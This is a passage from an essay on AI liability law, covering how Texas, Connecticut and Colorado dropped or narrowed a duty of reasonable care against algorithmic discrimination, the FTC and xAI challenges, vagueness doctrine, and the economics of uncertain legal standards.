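In Texas, State Representative Giovanni Capriglione proposed the reasonable-care standard and then helped replace it. His *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, filed in December 2024 as HB 1709, went further than Colorado's law in several ways. It put the duty of reasonable care on distributors as well as developers and deployers. A company that had reason to know a system broke the rules had to withdraw it or stop using it immediately. The bill also defined risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which is the P × L side of Hand's formula.

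Bloomberg Government's *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025) called the proposed Texas bill the strictest state-level restriction on AI in the country. The Texas Legislature instead enacted HB 149, now codified as *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026.

| | HB 1709 as filed | HB 149 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Use reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable risks | Do not develop or deploy a system with intent to discriminate unlawfully |
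| Unequal results without intent | Could show a lack of care | Not enough alone to prove intent |
| Impact assessments | Every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification | None |
| Risk management policy | Required of developers and deployers | None |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Any high-risk system that interacts with consumers | Government agencies and health care providers |
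| Manipulation | Banned if harmful distortion of behavior is the aim or the effect | Banned if the system intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime |
| Social scoring | Banned for everyone | Banned for government |
| Presumption of reasonable care | For companies that performed their duties | For everyone, without conditions |
| Time to cure before a suit | 30 days | 60 days |
| Fine for an uncured but curable violation | $50,000 to $100,000 | $10,000 to $12,000 |

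The software company in the earlier hiring example would not be liable under Texas's HB 149, because it was careless about age bias but never meant to exclude anybody. The attorney general would need evidence of intent, such as an e-mail in which a manager asked for fewer older hires. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes Texas as requiring both intent and an adverse outcome. The statute is slightly broader, because it bans developing or deploying a system with the forbidden intent whether or not anyone loses a job, although the state cannot collect a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed.

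HB 149 keeps most of the impact assessment as questions the attorney general may ask after receiving a complaint about a company. They cover the system's purpose, training data, outputs and known limitations, and how the company monitors the system. HB 1709 would have made deployers write much of this down in advance. Under HB 149, a company may never have to think about these matters unless somebody complains, and an applicant who does not know that software was involved is unlikely to complain.

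HB 149 keeps one sentence of the old standard, which creates "a rebuttable presumption that a person used reasonable care as required under this chapter", but nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care. The sentence looks left over from HB 1709, which tied the presumption to an actual duty. Courts try to give every clause some effect, so a defendant might argue that a presumption of care makes intent less likely. That argument would be weak, because a company can take great care in carrying out a discriminatory plan.

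Under HB 149, a defendant is not liable if somebody else uses its system in a prohibited way, which strongly protects developers when their customers misuse a system. A defendant is also not liable if it discovers the violation through feedback or testing, or by following a state agency's guidelines. The same defense covers violations found in an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized framework.

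A company can discover its own intentional discrimination because large companies often do not know what their staff are doing. Suppose a tenant-screening firm learns from a customer that one of the firm's engineers built a filter to reject people born abroad. Read literally, the defense protects the firm as soon as it makes the discovery, because, unlike Colorado's enacted defense, it does not require a cure. Keeping the filter would still be risky, since using it after the discovery would probably be a new intentional violation, which the defense might not cover.

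In IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, Capriglione said of the final law, HB 149, that "we didn't want to be overburdensome" and that he had wanted to protect people from some of the biggest harms while listening to industry. The law covers deliberate discrimination, which civil rights law already prohibited, but not the carelessness that HB 1709 was written to address.

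### Connecticut drops the duty twice

Connecticut State Senator James Maroney spent three years on AI legislation. His 2024 and 2025 bills passed the state Senate but failed under a veto threat from Governor Ned Lamont, a fellow Democrat, according to Pluribus News.

Connecticut's 2025 bill, SB 2, started out close to Colorado's Act. From October 2026, it would have required reasonable care from developers, deployers and "integrators", companies that build somebody else's high-risk system into their own product. Each would have received a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care by complying with the bill's other requirements, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025). The bill was less strict than Colorado's Act on reporting. A developer would have had to notify the attorney general only after its system had caused, or probably caused,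 discrimination against at least 1,000 people. Violators would also have had a one-year grace period to cure violations.

Maroney removed the duty from Connecticut's bill on May 14, 2025, hours before the Senate voted on it. He had announced that he was rewriting the two sections on algorithmic discrimination to encourage precautions instead of requiring them, but he cut both sections, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*. A revised analysis from the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research shows that the amended bill no longer contained any duties for developers. It required companies using high-risk systems to tell people about the system before a decision, give reasons for an adverse decision, and let people correct wrong data and appeal decisions based on it.

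In News 12 Connecticut's *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*, State Senator Gary Winfield said the weakened bill would do little to protect minorities, though he voted for it. Governor Lamont worried in the same report about a "patchwork quilt" of state rules and about scaring away startups. That objection applies to any state AI law, which may be why dropping the duty of care did not save the bill. The amendment may even have left some business owners worse off. It deleted nearly all the exemptions, so every business would have had to tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI system, as *Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain* (2025), from CBIA, the state's main business association, pointed out.

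In 2026 Maroney finally got the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act passed. According to Arnold & Porter, it deals with discrimination by amending the state's existing anti-discrimination statute. An employer cannot defend itself by blaming the software, and a court may treat testing for bias as a mitigating factor. The act also regulates chatbots and protects whistleblowers at frontier AI companies.

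The testing provision keeps a little of the duty of care's intended effect. An employer that never tested its hiring software might have violated SB 2 as first written for that reason alone. Under the 2026 act, an employer faces a claim only if discrimination occurs, but having tested its software may reduce what it owes. Maroney briefly proposed a similar incentive in 2025.

### How Colorado abandoned its own standard

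Colorado's legislators failed to amend the 2024 Act in their regular 2025 session. The Act was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, so Governor Polis called a special session in August. Every compromise proposed there also stalled, according to Arnold & Porter. Days before the session closed, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the Act, proposed delaying it instead, and the legislature moved the effective date to June 30, 2026.

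Polis then convened a working group of technology companies, other industry representatives, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement. Pressure was also building from outside the state. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order critical of state laws on algorithmic discrimination, and in April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the Act. Polis himself had publicly supported a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation, which 40 attorneys general, including Colorado's, had opposed, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

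The working group's proposal became the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The legislature was considering the bill on May 1 and passed it on May 12, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology* (2026). Rodriguez sponsored the replacement too. The new rules take effect on January 1, 2027.

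The 2024 duty of care therefore never took effect in practice, and it has no enforcement record. SB 26-189 does not repeal the 2024 duties until January 2027 and leaves their old start date in place, so they seem to have been law for the second half of 2026. But only the attorney general could have enforced them. He had said that he would not, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026), and in April a federal court had ordered him not to begin enforcement while it considered xAI's request to block the law.

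### What the 2026 law removes and requires

SB 26-189 governs "automated decision-making technology" that processes personal data and materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services. Its obligations on developers and deployers are mostly about information:

| | 2024 Act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Removed |
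| Risk programs, impact assessments, annual reviews | Deployers | Removed |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Notice before a decision | Included the system's purpose and the nature of the decision | States that a system is in use and how to learn more; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Principal reasons, plus the system's role | Within 30 days: the decision and the system's role, with more on request |
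| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes, after an adverse decision |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Small deployers | Partly exempt | Not exempt |
| Time to cure before a suit | None | 60 days, until 2030 |

The new law centers on notice, explanation, correction and human review, but the 2024 Act had versions of all four, and in some respects the new versions are weaker. A rejected applicant is entitled to learn that software ranked her application and, on request, which product it was and what kinds of personal data it used. The statute does not expressly entitle her to the reasons for her low score, although the attorney general must write rules on these disclosures and could require more.

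Human review is an exception, because the new law specifies what the reviewer must do. The reviewer must have the authority and training to overturn the decision, must consider the relevant evidence, and may not default to the software's output. A manager who glances at a score and clicks "confirm" would not meet these requirements. A company can still refuse a review that is not commercially reasonable, and an employer with 5,000 rejected applicants will be tempted to refuse on that ground.

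Developers must give deployers instructions, a description of the training data, and the system's known limitations, risks and harmful uses. The 2024 Act also covered reasonably foreseeable risks, whether or not the developer had looked for them. Because SB 26-189 covers only known risks, a developer that does not test has less to disclose, which adds to the reasons Ramakrishnan saw for companies not to investigate their own products.

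Completing the list also gives a company much less legal protection than it did under the 2024 Act. The presumption of reasonable care disappeared along with the duty, and SB 26-189 states twice that compliance with it is no defense to a violation of any other law. A deployer that sends every notice on time has satisfied only the attorney general's disclosure rules.

Only the attorney general can enforce those rules. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to Arnold & Porter. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be cured, the company gets 60 days to cure it, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the work in the fiscal year that began in July 2026, assuming it would take four-tenths of one employee's time. The law will be in force for only half of that year, but the funding is still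 very little for a statute that covers most of the state's employers, lenders and landlords.

### Dividing fault between developer and deployer

To address discrimination, SB 26-189 relies on existing Colorado laws, chiefly the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act. The bill provides that a developer or deployer "may be held liable" under those laws when software materially influenced an unlawful decision, and that a court must divide fault between them according to their relative responsibility.

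Suppose a court awards $100,000 to a group of older applicants and finds the software company 70 percent at fault and the employer 30 percent. The company would owe $70,000 and the employer $30,000. The new law does not create joint and several liability, under which the applicants could collect the full $100,000 from either defendant. If the software company is bankrupt, they may lose most of their award, unless some existing rule lets them recover the company's share from the employer.

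A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. This resembles the 2024 Act's limit to "intended and contracted uses", but now any one of the listed conditions is enough. A company that gives away hiring software without a contract can therefore be liable, which the old wording left in doubt. If an employer uses the software for layoffs and the developer's marketing and manuals did not cover that use, only the employer faces the claim.

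The law also voids contract terms that would make one party pay for the other's discrimination. Without that rule, a large software vendor could require small employers to cover its legal costs, and the division of fault would have little practical effect. Companies may still buy insurance.

The statute does not define fault, so a court will need a way to reach figures like 70 and 30. It will probably ask who could have found the bias, what a test would have cost and whether anyone ignored a warning. The duty of reasonable care would have raised the same questions. The attorney general could have asked them under the 2024 Act before anyone was rejected, but under SB 26-189 they come up only after a plaintiff has proved unlawful discrimination.

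Courts will have to decide how far the section extends existing law. Colorado's anti-discrimination statute mainly covers employers, landlords and businesses open to the public, and a software company may be none of these. The words "may be held liable" suggest that it can still be a defendant. But SB 26-189 creates no new right to sue, so a plaintiff has to find a claim under the older statute that applies to the company.

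### The arguments over the change

Business groups argued that the cost of complying with the 2024 Act would fall disproportionately on small companies, which could not afford full risk programs. Polis shared that concern. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that a startup may prefer an uncertain standard applied case by case, because it would rather accept some risk of a lawsuit than spend scarce money on paperwork for one that may never come. Other states had also declined to follow Colorado, leaving it an outlier.

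Cost is a stronger argument against the list of requirements than against the duty of reasonable care. Reasonable care depends on the burden of a precaution, so a ten-person firm using a standard product would have had to do less than a national employer. SB 26-189 drops the exemption for small deployers, so some firms that would have been exempt from parts of the old list must meet every requirement on the new, shorter one.

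Labor, consumer, civil rights and privacy groups had supported the 2024 Act throughout. EPIC objected that the law replacing it removed "important safety and testing requirements", that many industries likely to use automated decisions are exempt, and that individuals still cannot sue over violations. The new law treats insurers that are subject to the state's separate rules on algorithms as already compliant. Except in employment decisions, it also exempts most health care organizations from everything but a general notice and some disclosures about financial assistance.

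The 2024 Act did not let individuals sue either, so that part of EPIC's complaint is about something the new law failed to fix. The loss of testing is more serious. In the hiring example, a rejected applicant would receive a notice that software had played a part. Without it she might never suspect the software, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that such disclosures help people bring discrimination claims. But the notice would cover only her own case, so she could not learn from it that the software favored younger applicants by more than two to one. The employer's annual review under the 2024 Act would probably have revealed that.

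Supporters of the new law can answer that the prospect of a discrimination suit gives employers a reason to check for bias anyway. That is plausible for a large employer with lawyers, but less so for a small one that assumes its vendor has done the testing. Neither the forecasts of ruinous costs nor the hope that annual reviews would have caught biased software has been tested.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) calls the old obligations burdensome, which is reasonable. It also calls the new consumer rights "enhanced", which fits the detailed definition of human review but not the explanation or the notice, both of which tell people less than before.

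### The Federal Trade Commission's response

Federal objections to Colorado's law continued after legislators narrowed it. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The FTC cited the 2024 Act as an example of states making companies build ideological bias into their models. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC added that the new version "poses many of the same concerns" and that federal law may override it.

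The FTC's theory rests on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. According to the proposal, SB 26-189's liability provisions pressure developers to alter their models' outputs, and the alterations may themselves violate Section 5. In the hiring example, the software company could close most of the age gap by deleting graduation dates, but the tool would then be slightly worse at predicting which applicants resemble past successful hires. If the company markets the tool as the best predictor of that resemblance and makes the change quietly to avoid a lawsuit, it might be deceiving its customers.

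Disclosure seems to solve most of that problem. Arnold & Porter advises developers to keep records showing that they changed a model's outputs for legitimate and disclosed reasons. A developer that tells its customers it has removed graduation dates to prevent age discrimination is unlikely to be misleading them.

The theory is also too broad. The provisions the FTC objects to make companies liable only for discrimination that state law already forbids. If the pressure of that liability is enough to displace a state law, the same reasoning would threaten any state's anti-discrimination statute whenever an employer uses software to make a decision. The conflict does not depend on a duty of reasonable care, so removing the duty did not end the dispute. The FTC accepted public comments until July 31. A policy statement gives an agency's view of the law and does not bind courts, so companies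 in Colorado still have to prepare for January 1, 2027.

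## The objection that reasonable care is too vague

Companies that opposed SB 1047 and Colorado's 2024 Act complained that they could not tell in advance what the laws would require. This is a serious complaint for AI. A café owner who is unsure whether to put down a rubber mat can check what the café next door does, but a developer that is unsure whether three months of testing is enough has only a few competitors to compare itself with, and many dangers have no accepted test. The developer has to decide before release, and a jury might judge that decision four years later, knowing that a disaster followed.

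An attorney general could sue only one of several companies that had done much the same thing. A cautious company might respond by testing far more than makes sense, or by keeping its product out of the state.

The objection is that firms cannot know what complies, that officials can enforce selectively, and that firms will take too many precautions or stay away. The first two claims fall under the constitutional rule against vague laws, while the third is a question for economics.

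### What the companies' letters attacked

SB 1047's drafters switched to reasonable care only in August 2024, so most of the letters about vagueness concern earlier wording. On August 2, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, told Senator Wiener that the bill was "troublingly vague". Its main example was "reasonable assurance", which the draft hardly defined. The criticism was good, and switching to a standard that courts have applied for generations partly answered it. The firm also objected that executives would have to describe the size of possible harms under penalty of perjury, and the August amendments removed that too.

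Other opponents' objections were more out of date. The venture capital association NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) complained of "exceedingly ambiguous" standards, but it quoted the old requirement to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, which the drafters had replaced by June. In August, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, was still describing the "positive safety determination". A coalition letter published by SIIA (2024), a software trade association, had called the requirements "vague and impractical" in May, when that criticism was still current. In Fortune (2024), the AI executive Daniel Jeffries worried about an unelected board applying "vague safety standards on a whim". The final bill kept a board but required developers only to consider its guidance on preventing risk.

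Meta objected instead to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, because there were no benchmarks for the safety testing the bill called for. House Science Committee Democrats made a similar point after the August amendments, calling the available standards and evaluations "significantly underdeveloped".

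The change to reasonable care does not answer this objection, since a developer would still have had to choose among unvalidated tests. But the objection applies at least as strongly to a detailed list of requirements, because legislators cannot require a reliable test that nobody has invented. A duty of care requires only what a careful developer could do with existing tests.

Some of the best-known opponents did not complain about the reasonable-care standard. OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models and warned that engineers would leave California. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) objected to duplicating federal work and to the effect on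 open-source models. Google predicted that California would become one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The same article quotes a letter, sent before the final amendments, in which the startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders did complain of "vague language".

Of all these letters, only NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which eight groups signed, mentions reasonable care. The groups did not call the phrase vague. They thought the state should punish people who misuse models and leave developers alone. They did find it ambiguous which models the bill covered, because coverage depended on the average market price of computing power and large customers negotiate their own prices. They feared that this would leave developers "subject to regulatory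 whim". The bill, however, let developers estimate the average price themselves, as long as they did so reasonably.

### What the Constitution requires

The Supreme Court's usual test for vagueness comes from *United States v. Williams* (2008). A law violates due process if it fails to give a person of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it prohibits, or if it is so standardless that it authorizes or encourages "seriously discriminatory enforcement".

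Reasonableness standards have survived vagueness challenges for more than a century, even in criminal law. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the government had prosecuted executives in the turpentine and rosin trade under the Sherman Act, which the Court had recently read to ban only unreasonable restraints of trade. The defendants argued that this standard was too vague to support a criminal conviction. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes answered that the law is full of cases in which a man's fate depends on "estimating rightly" some matter of degree, meaning as the jury later estimates it. A killing, for example, may be murder, manslaughter or an accident, depending on how dangerous the act was. The Court rejected the vagueness argument, though it reversed the convictions because of errors in the jury instructions.

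A statute that uses the word "unreasonable" can still be too vague. In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the Supreme Court struck down a law against "unjust or unreasonable" prices for necessities because it gave grocers no standard for judging a price. A duty of care gives a developer more guidance, because the developer knows that a court will compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, even if the developer cannot predict the result.

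*Johnson v. United States* (2015), the modern case that critics of open standards might cite, struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk" of injury. The government warned that this would endanger dozens of other laws about risk. Justice Antonin Scalia, quoting *Nash*, replied that the Court did not doubt laws that apply a qualitative standard such as "substantial risk" to real-world conduct. The sentencing clause was different because judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime, such as burglary, and rate its danger, regardless of what the defendant had actually done.

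Under SB 1047, a court would have examined a particular company's tests, safety protocol and model, which are real-world facts. A developer would have had its best constitutional argument in a suit brought before any harm, when the attorney general would have had to forecast who might misuse the model and how. That is a little like imagining the ordinary burglary. A skeptical judge might reply that the comparison fails because experts can test an existing model, unlike an imaginary burglary.

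Businesses have an even harder time than criminal defendants when they challenge a law as too vague. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), an Illinois village required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, and a shop that sold pipes and rolling papers sued. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance, explaining that economic regulation faces a less strict vagueness test because businesses can read the law before they act and may be able to ask officials what it means. Courts also tolerate more vagueness when the penalties are civil. SB 1047's duty and Colorado's both applied to businesses and carried civil penalties.

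The Court's remarks on free speech in *Hoffman Estates* are more useful to AI companies, because a law that threatens to inhibit speech faces a stricter test. If courts treat a chatbot's answers as its developer's speech, a duty to control those answers will have to be more precise. Even then, a standard of reasonable care might survive. Since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Court has let states hold publishers liable for negligently making false and damaging statements about private individuals.

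The fear of selective enforcement is reasonable, though an open standard does not let an attorney general decide what care means. Under SB 1047, a court would have decided that after hearing both sides. Officials can also choose their targets under clear rules, as when a police officer tickets one driver while faster cars go by. But an innocent driver can end the matter quickly by pointing to the speed limit, while a developer that had taken reasonable care might have needed two years of litigation to establish it. That gives an unfair official some power, even if the official would eventually lose.

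### The experience of data security

Courts have already considered an open-ended legal standard for technology companies. The FTC sues companies with careless data security under its general power over unfair business practices, although the statute lists no security measures.

Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole payment card data belonging to more than 619,000 customers, according to the FTC. The agency alleged that the company used easily guessed passwords, stored card numbers in readable text and lacked firewalls at critical points. Wyndham replied that the FTC had never told companies what security they needed.

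In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the Third Circuit let the suit go ahead. The statute directs courts to weigh the injury to consumers against the benefits of a practice. The court thought this required Wyndham to compare the likely harm from weak security with the cost of improving it, which is close to Hand's formula. The court accepted that some cases would be borderline, but held that the Constitution did not entitle a company to a rule that eliminated them. Wyndham's case was not borderline, at least on the FTC's allegations, and certainly not after the second break-in. The parties settled later that year, so no court decided exactly which precautions Wyndham should have taken.

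The FTC lost its case against LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory. An employee had installed a file-sharing program that exposed a file with information on about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered the laboratory to set up a security program "reasonably designed" to protect such data. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out the order. The court assumed that LabMD's carelessness had been an unfair practice, but held that an order must tell a company what to do or stop doing, because violating an order can lead to severe penalties. Otherwise a judge would have to decide, dispute by dispute, which security measures the company needed.

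Together the decisions suggest that a legislature can write a general standard but that a court order enforcing it must be specific. This would have mattered under SB 1047, because an injunction was the attorney general's main remedy before any harm. If other courts had followed *LabMD*, the attorney general would have needed an order that named a precaution, such as four weeks of outside testing on a copy of the model with its refusals removed, rather than a general order to take reasonable care. The developer would then have known what it had to do before it risked punishment for disobeying the order.

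A specific order comes too late to help the company that receives it, but it helps other companies. By the time of the Wyndham suit, the FTC had published a security guide for businesses and a series of complaints against careless companies, and the Third Circuit counted both against Wyndham. In 2024, frontier developers had no comparable guide or series of complaints.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

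xAI directly attacked the reasonable-care duty in a suit it filed against Colorado's attorney general in federal court on April 9, 2026. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the 2024 Act on free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection grounds.

Most of xAI's count on vagueness concerns terms other than "reasonable care". xAI wrote that "reasonable care" and "reasonably foreseeable" are "undefined and uncertain", without elaborating. It asked more specific questions about other terms, such as whose perception matters when the Act protects a "perceived" trait, how many consumer complaints amount to a "credible report" of discrimination, and whether the exception for redressing "historical discrimination" covers the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging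 Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* lists reasonable care among the essential terms that xAI considers undefined, but xAI left it off the list in its own introduction.

The lack of a definition is not a serious problem for the state, because when legislators use an old common-law term without defining it, courts normally assume that they intended its common-law meaning. xAI has better grounds for questioning terms such as "historical discrimination", which have no such history.

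In its argument about interstate commerce, xAI said that a developer could not tell when it had adjusted a model enough to have taken reasonable care against discrimination. In principle, the developer can stop when the next adjustment would cost more than the harm it would prevent. But the harm from discrimination is harder to value in dollars than property damage, and correcting a model's treatment of one group may worsen its treatment of another.

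xAI also objected that the attorney general could both write the rules and enforce them, and might do so against "political opponents". The power to write rules partly helps the state, because under *Hoffman Estates* a company's chance to get clarification from officials counts against a finding of vagueness. That chance is worth little until the official finishes some rules, and the attorney general had not done so when xAI sued.

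The Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side on April 24, with an argument that does not depend on whether reasonable care is vague. It argued that the Act pressured companies to adjust their systems by demographic group, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. A federal statute lets the government intervene in equal protection cases that the U.S. attorney general certifies as important, and Colorado did not oppose the department's request.

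Three days later, a magistrate judge barred Colorado from investigating or suing anyone under the Act until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order extends to any replacement law passed in the same legislative session, so it also covers the disclosure law Colorado adopted in May.

xAI had not yet made that request, and its deadline is unclear. The judge gave it 28 days from the final adoption of "rulemaking implementing SB24-205 or any legislation that may replace or amend" it. Davis Wright Tremaine counted from the signing of the new law and arrived at June 11. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) also thought that new legislation would start the clock. But the words could equally refer to rules that implement the new law, which the attorney general has until January 2027 to write. It is an unfortunate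 sentence to have in a case about vagueness.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket, updated on November 16, shows no injunction request and no amended complaint. The case remains open, and the court has not ruled on any of xAI's claims. Since the new law drops the duty of care, the court will probably never decide whether Colorado's duty was too vague.

### How uncertainty changes the amount of care

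A standard can satisfy the Constitution and still be bad policy. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that SB 1047 would have a "chilling effect" while companies waited for courts to explain it. Economists have studied that prediction, and their findings are more mixed than the companies suggested.

Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that uncertainty about a legal standard can lead a firm to take either more or less care than the law requires. A firm may take more because extra care lowers the chance that a court will find it careless, or less because it may escape liability even if it is careless.

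Suppose each month of safety testing costs a developer $1 million. With no testing, the expected harm from its model is $12 million, and each month of testing reduces that harm by less than the month before. If a court finds the developer careless, the developer pays for the harm. The table compares three situations, in millions of dollars, with the lowest figure in each cost column in bold.

| Months of testing | Expected harm | Testing plus harm | Developer's cost if courts require three months | Developer's cost if the line is slightly uncertain | Developer's cost if the line is very uncertain |
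|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.7 | **4.9** |
| 3 | 4.0 | **7.0** | **3.0** | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 7.4 | 4.0 | **4.3** | 5.5 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.2 |

Three months is best for society, and a developer that knows courts will require three months chooses exactly that.

In the slightly uncertain case, the developer is sure to lose in court if it tests for less than two months. Its chance of losing is 90 percent after two months, 50 percent after three, 10 percent after four and zero after five. The fourth month costs $1 million but cuts its expected damages from $2 million to $340,000, so it tests for longer than it should.

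In the very uncertain case, the chance of losing is 65 percent with no testing and falls by only five percentage points with each month of testing. A third month still costs $1 million but saves only $860,000 in expected damages, so the developer stops at two months, which is too little.

Excessive care therefore seems most likely where everyone roughly knows what good practice is, as with a cheap bias test for hiring software. With catastrophic risks, a court's verdict may depend more on which expert it believes than on whether the developer spent an extra month testing. Too little care is at least as great a danger there as too much. People who worry about catastrophes thus have nearly the opposite reason from companies to want a clearer standard, because a vague one could let developers do too little.

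Uncertainty can also stop a developer from releasing a product at all. In the example, a developer that expects to earn $4 million before testing and liability would go ahead if it knew where the line was, because its cost would be $3 million. In the very uncertain case, its lowest cost is $4.9 million, so it would not. This is a loss to the public only if others would benefit enough from the product. Testing costs and harm total at least $7 million, so the public is better off without the model if the developer's $4 million is the only benefit, but loses a valuable product if customers would gain another $10 million.

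The letters offer little evidence that companies would have left California over the standard. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that Apple, HP and Tesla had moved their headquarters or built major facilities elsewhere, but those decisions came before SB 1047 and had other causes. It also cited Apple and Meta holding back AI products in the European Union, but EU law contains many detailed requirements, so the example does little to show that a list of specific requirements would keep companies in a state. Moving to Texas also would not free a developer from ordinary negligence law.

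### Whether a list would be better

Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), describes the choice between the two as largely one of timing. Officials work out what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court works out what a standard requires afterwards. Until the court decides, each firm has to pay for advice about what it will say. A good rule costs more to write at the start, so it is worth writing when the same question comes up often.

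For example, suppose it would cost a state $3 million to work out how companies should test hiring software. Without a rule, 5,000 employers might each spend $20,000 on advice, or $100 million in total, so the state should write the rule. But suppose a rule for testing frontier models for dangerous abilities would also cost $3 million. If five developers would each spend $200,000 on advice without it, the total is only $1 million, and the rule would be a poor investment even if it never needed revision.

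On this reasoning, the vagueness objection is stronger against Colorado's Act, which covered thousands of ordinary businesses, than against SB 1047, which covered a handful of very rich ones. Colorado's list of required steps and the safety protocols that SB 1047 required both provided some of the specificity of a rule.

Kaplow's argument implies that a standard may stay vague for rare disasters, because courts supply much of its content by deciding cases, and they may have no case to decide until a disaster has happened. That is a good reason to list the precautions people already understand, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, without waiting for a court.

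However, a list of required AI tests would go out of date quickly. In Andreessen Horowitz's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, Midha, an investor at the firm, complained that rules written around a fast-moving technology become obsolete "incredibly fast". Midha was criticizing the bill's computing-power thresholds, but the point applies equally to required tests.

An outdated rule can do harm. For years, security checklists required office workers to change their passwords every few months. In 2017 the National Institute of Standards and Technology advised against this, because people tended to respond by choosing weak passwords and changing a single character. Under a duty of reasonable care, a company could have dropped the practice as soon as the evidence was good enough, instead of waiting for somebody to amend a statutory checklist.

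Lists also encourage companies to complete the paperwork without thinking any further. Andreessen Horowitz made this argument about SB 1047's risk certifications, predicting that lawyers would tell startups to include "a litany of risks" to protect themselves, which would make the documents less informative. It cited research on financial reporting in which analysts made worse decisions once disclosures passed a certain length. The firm was criticizing the bill, but its argument is also a reason not to replace the duty of care with more required documents. A court applying reasonable care can ask why a company that filed a 200-page assessment didn't fix anything.

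Zvi thought that developers who disliked reasonable care would like the alternatives, a government checklist or strict liability, even less. Strict liability would remove the uncertainty about care, but few of the companies that called SB 1047 vague would have accepted it.

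## Safe harbors and other ways to give compliance legal weight

A legislature can make the duty of reasonable care more predictable by telling companies in advance how much their precautions will count in court. The weakest way is to list factors that a court must weigh, because a company can do well on every factor and still lose. SB 1047 did this with the quality of a developer's safety protocol.

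A rebuttable presumption, like Colorado's, is a little stronger, because the other side has to offer evidence to overcome it. An affirmative defense is stronger still, because a company that proves one wins even if the plaintiff has proved carelessness. Colorado and Texas offered such defenses to companies that discovered their own violations. Immunity on stated conditions usually protects companies most, because a company that meets the conditions isn't liable even if it was careless. If public documents prove that it met them, a judge may be able to dismiss the suit before the company hands over any internal records.

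These labels are only a rough guide, though, because the protection also depends on what the company has to prove. A "defense" that requires only a certificate can protect a company better than an "immunity" with demanding conditions.

### Ohio's defense for companies that follow a security framework

Rewarding companies for following a framework was already a familiar idea in data security. Customers whose data is stolen often sue the company that held it, claiming the company failed to use reasonable security.

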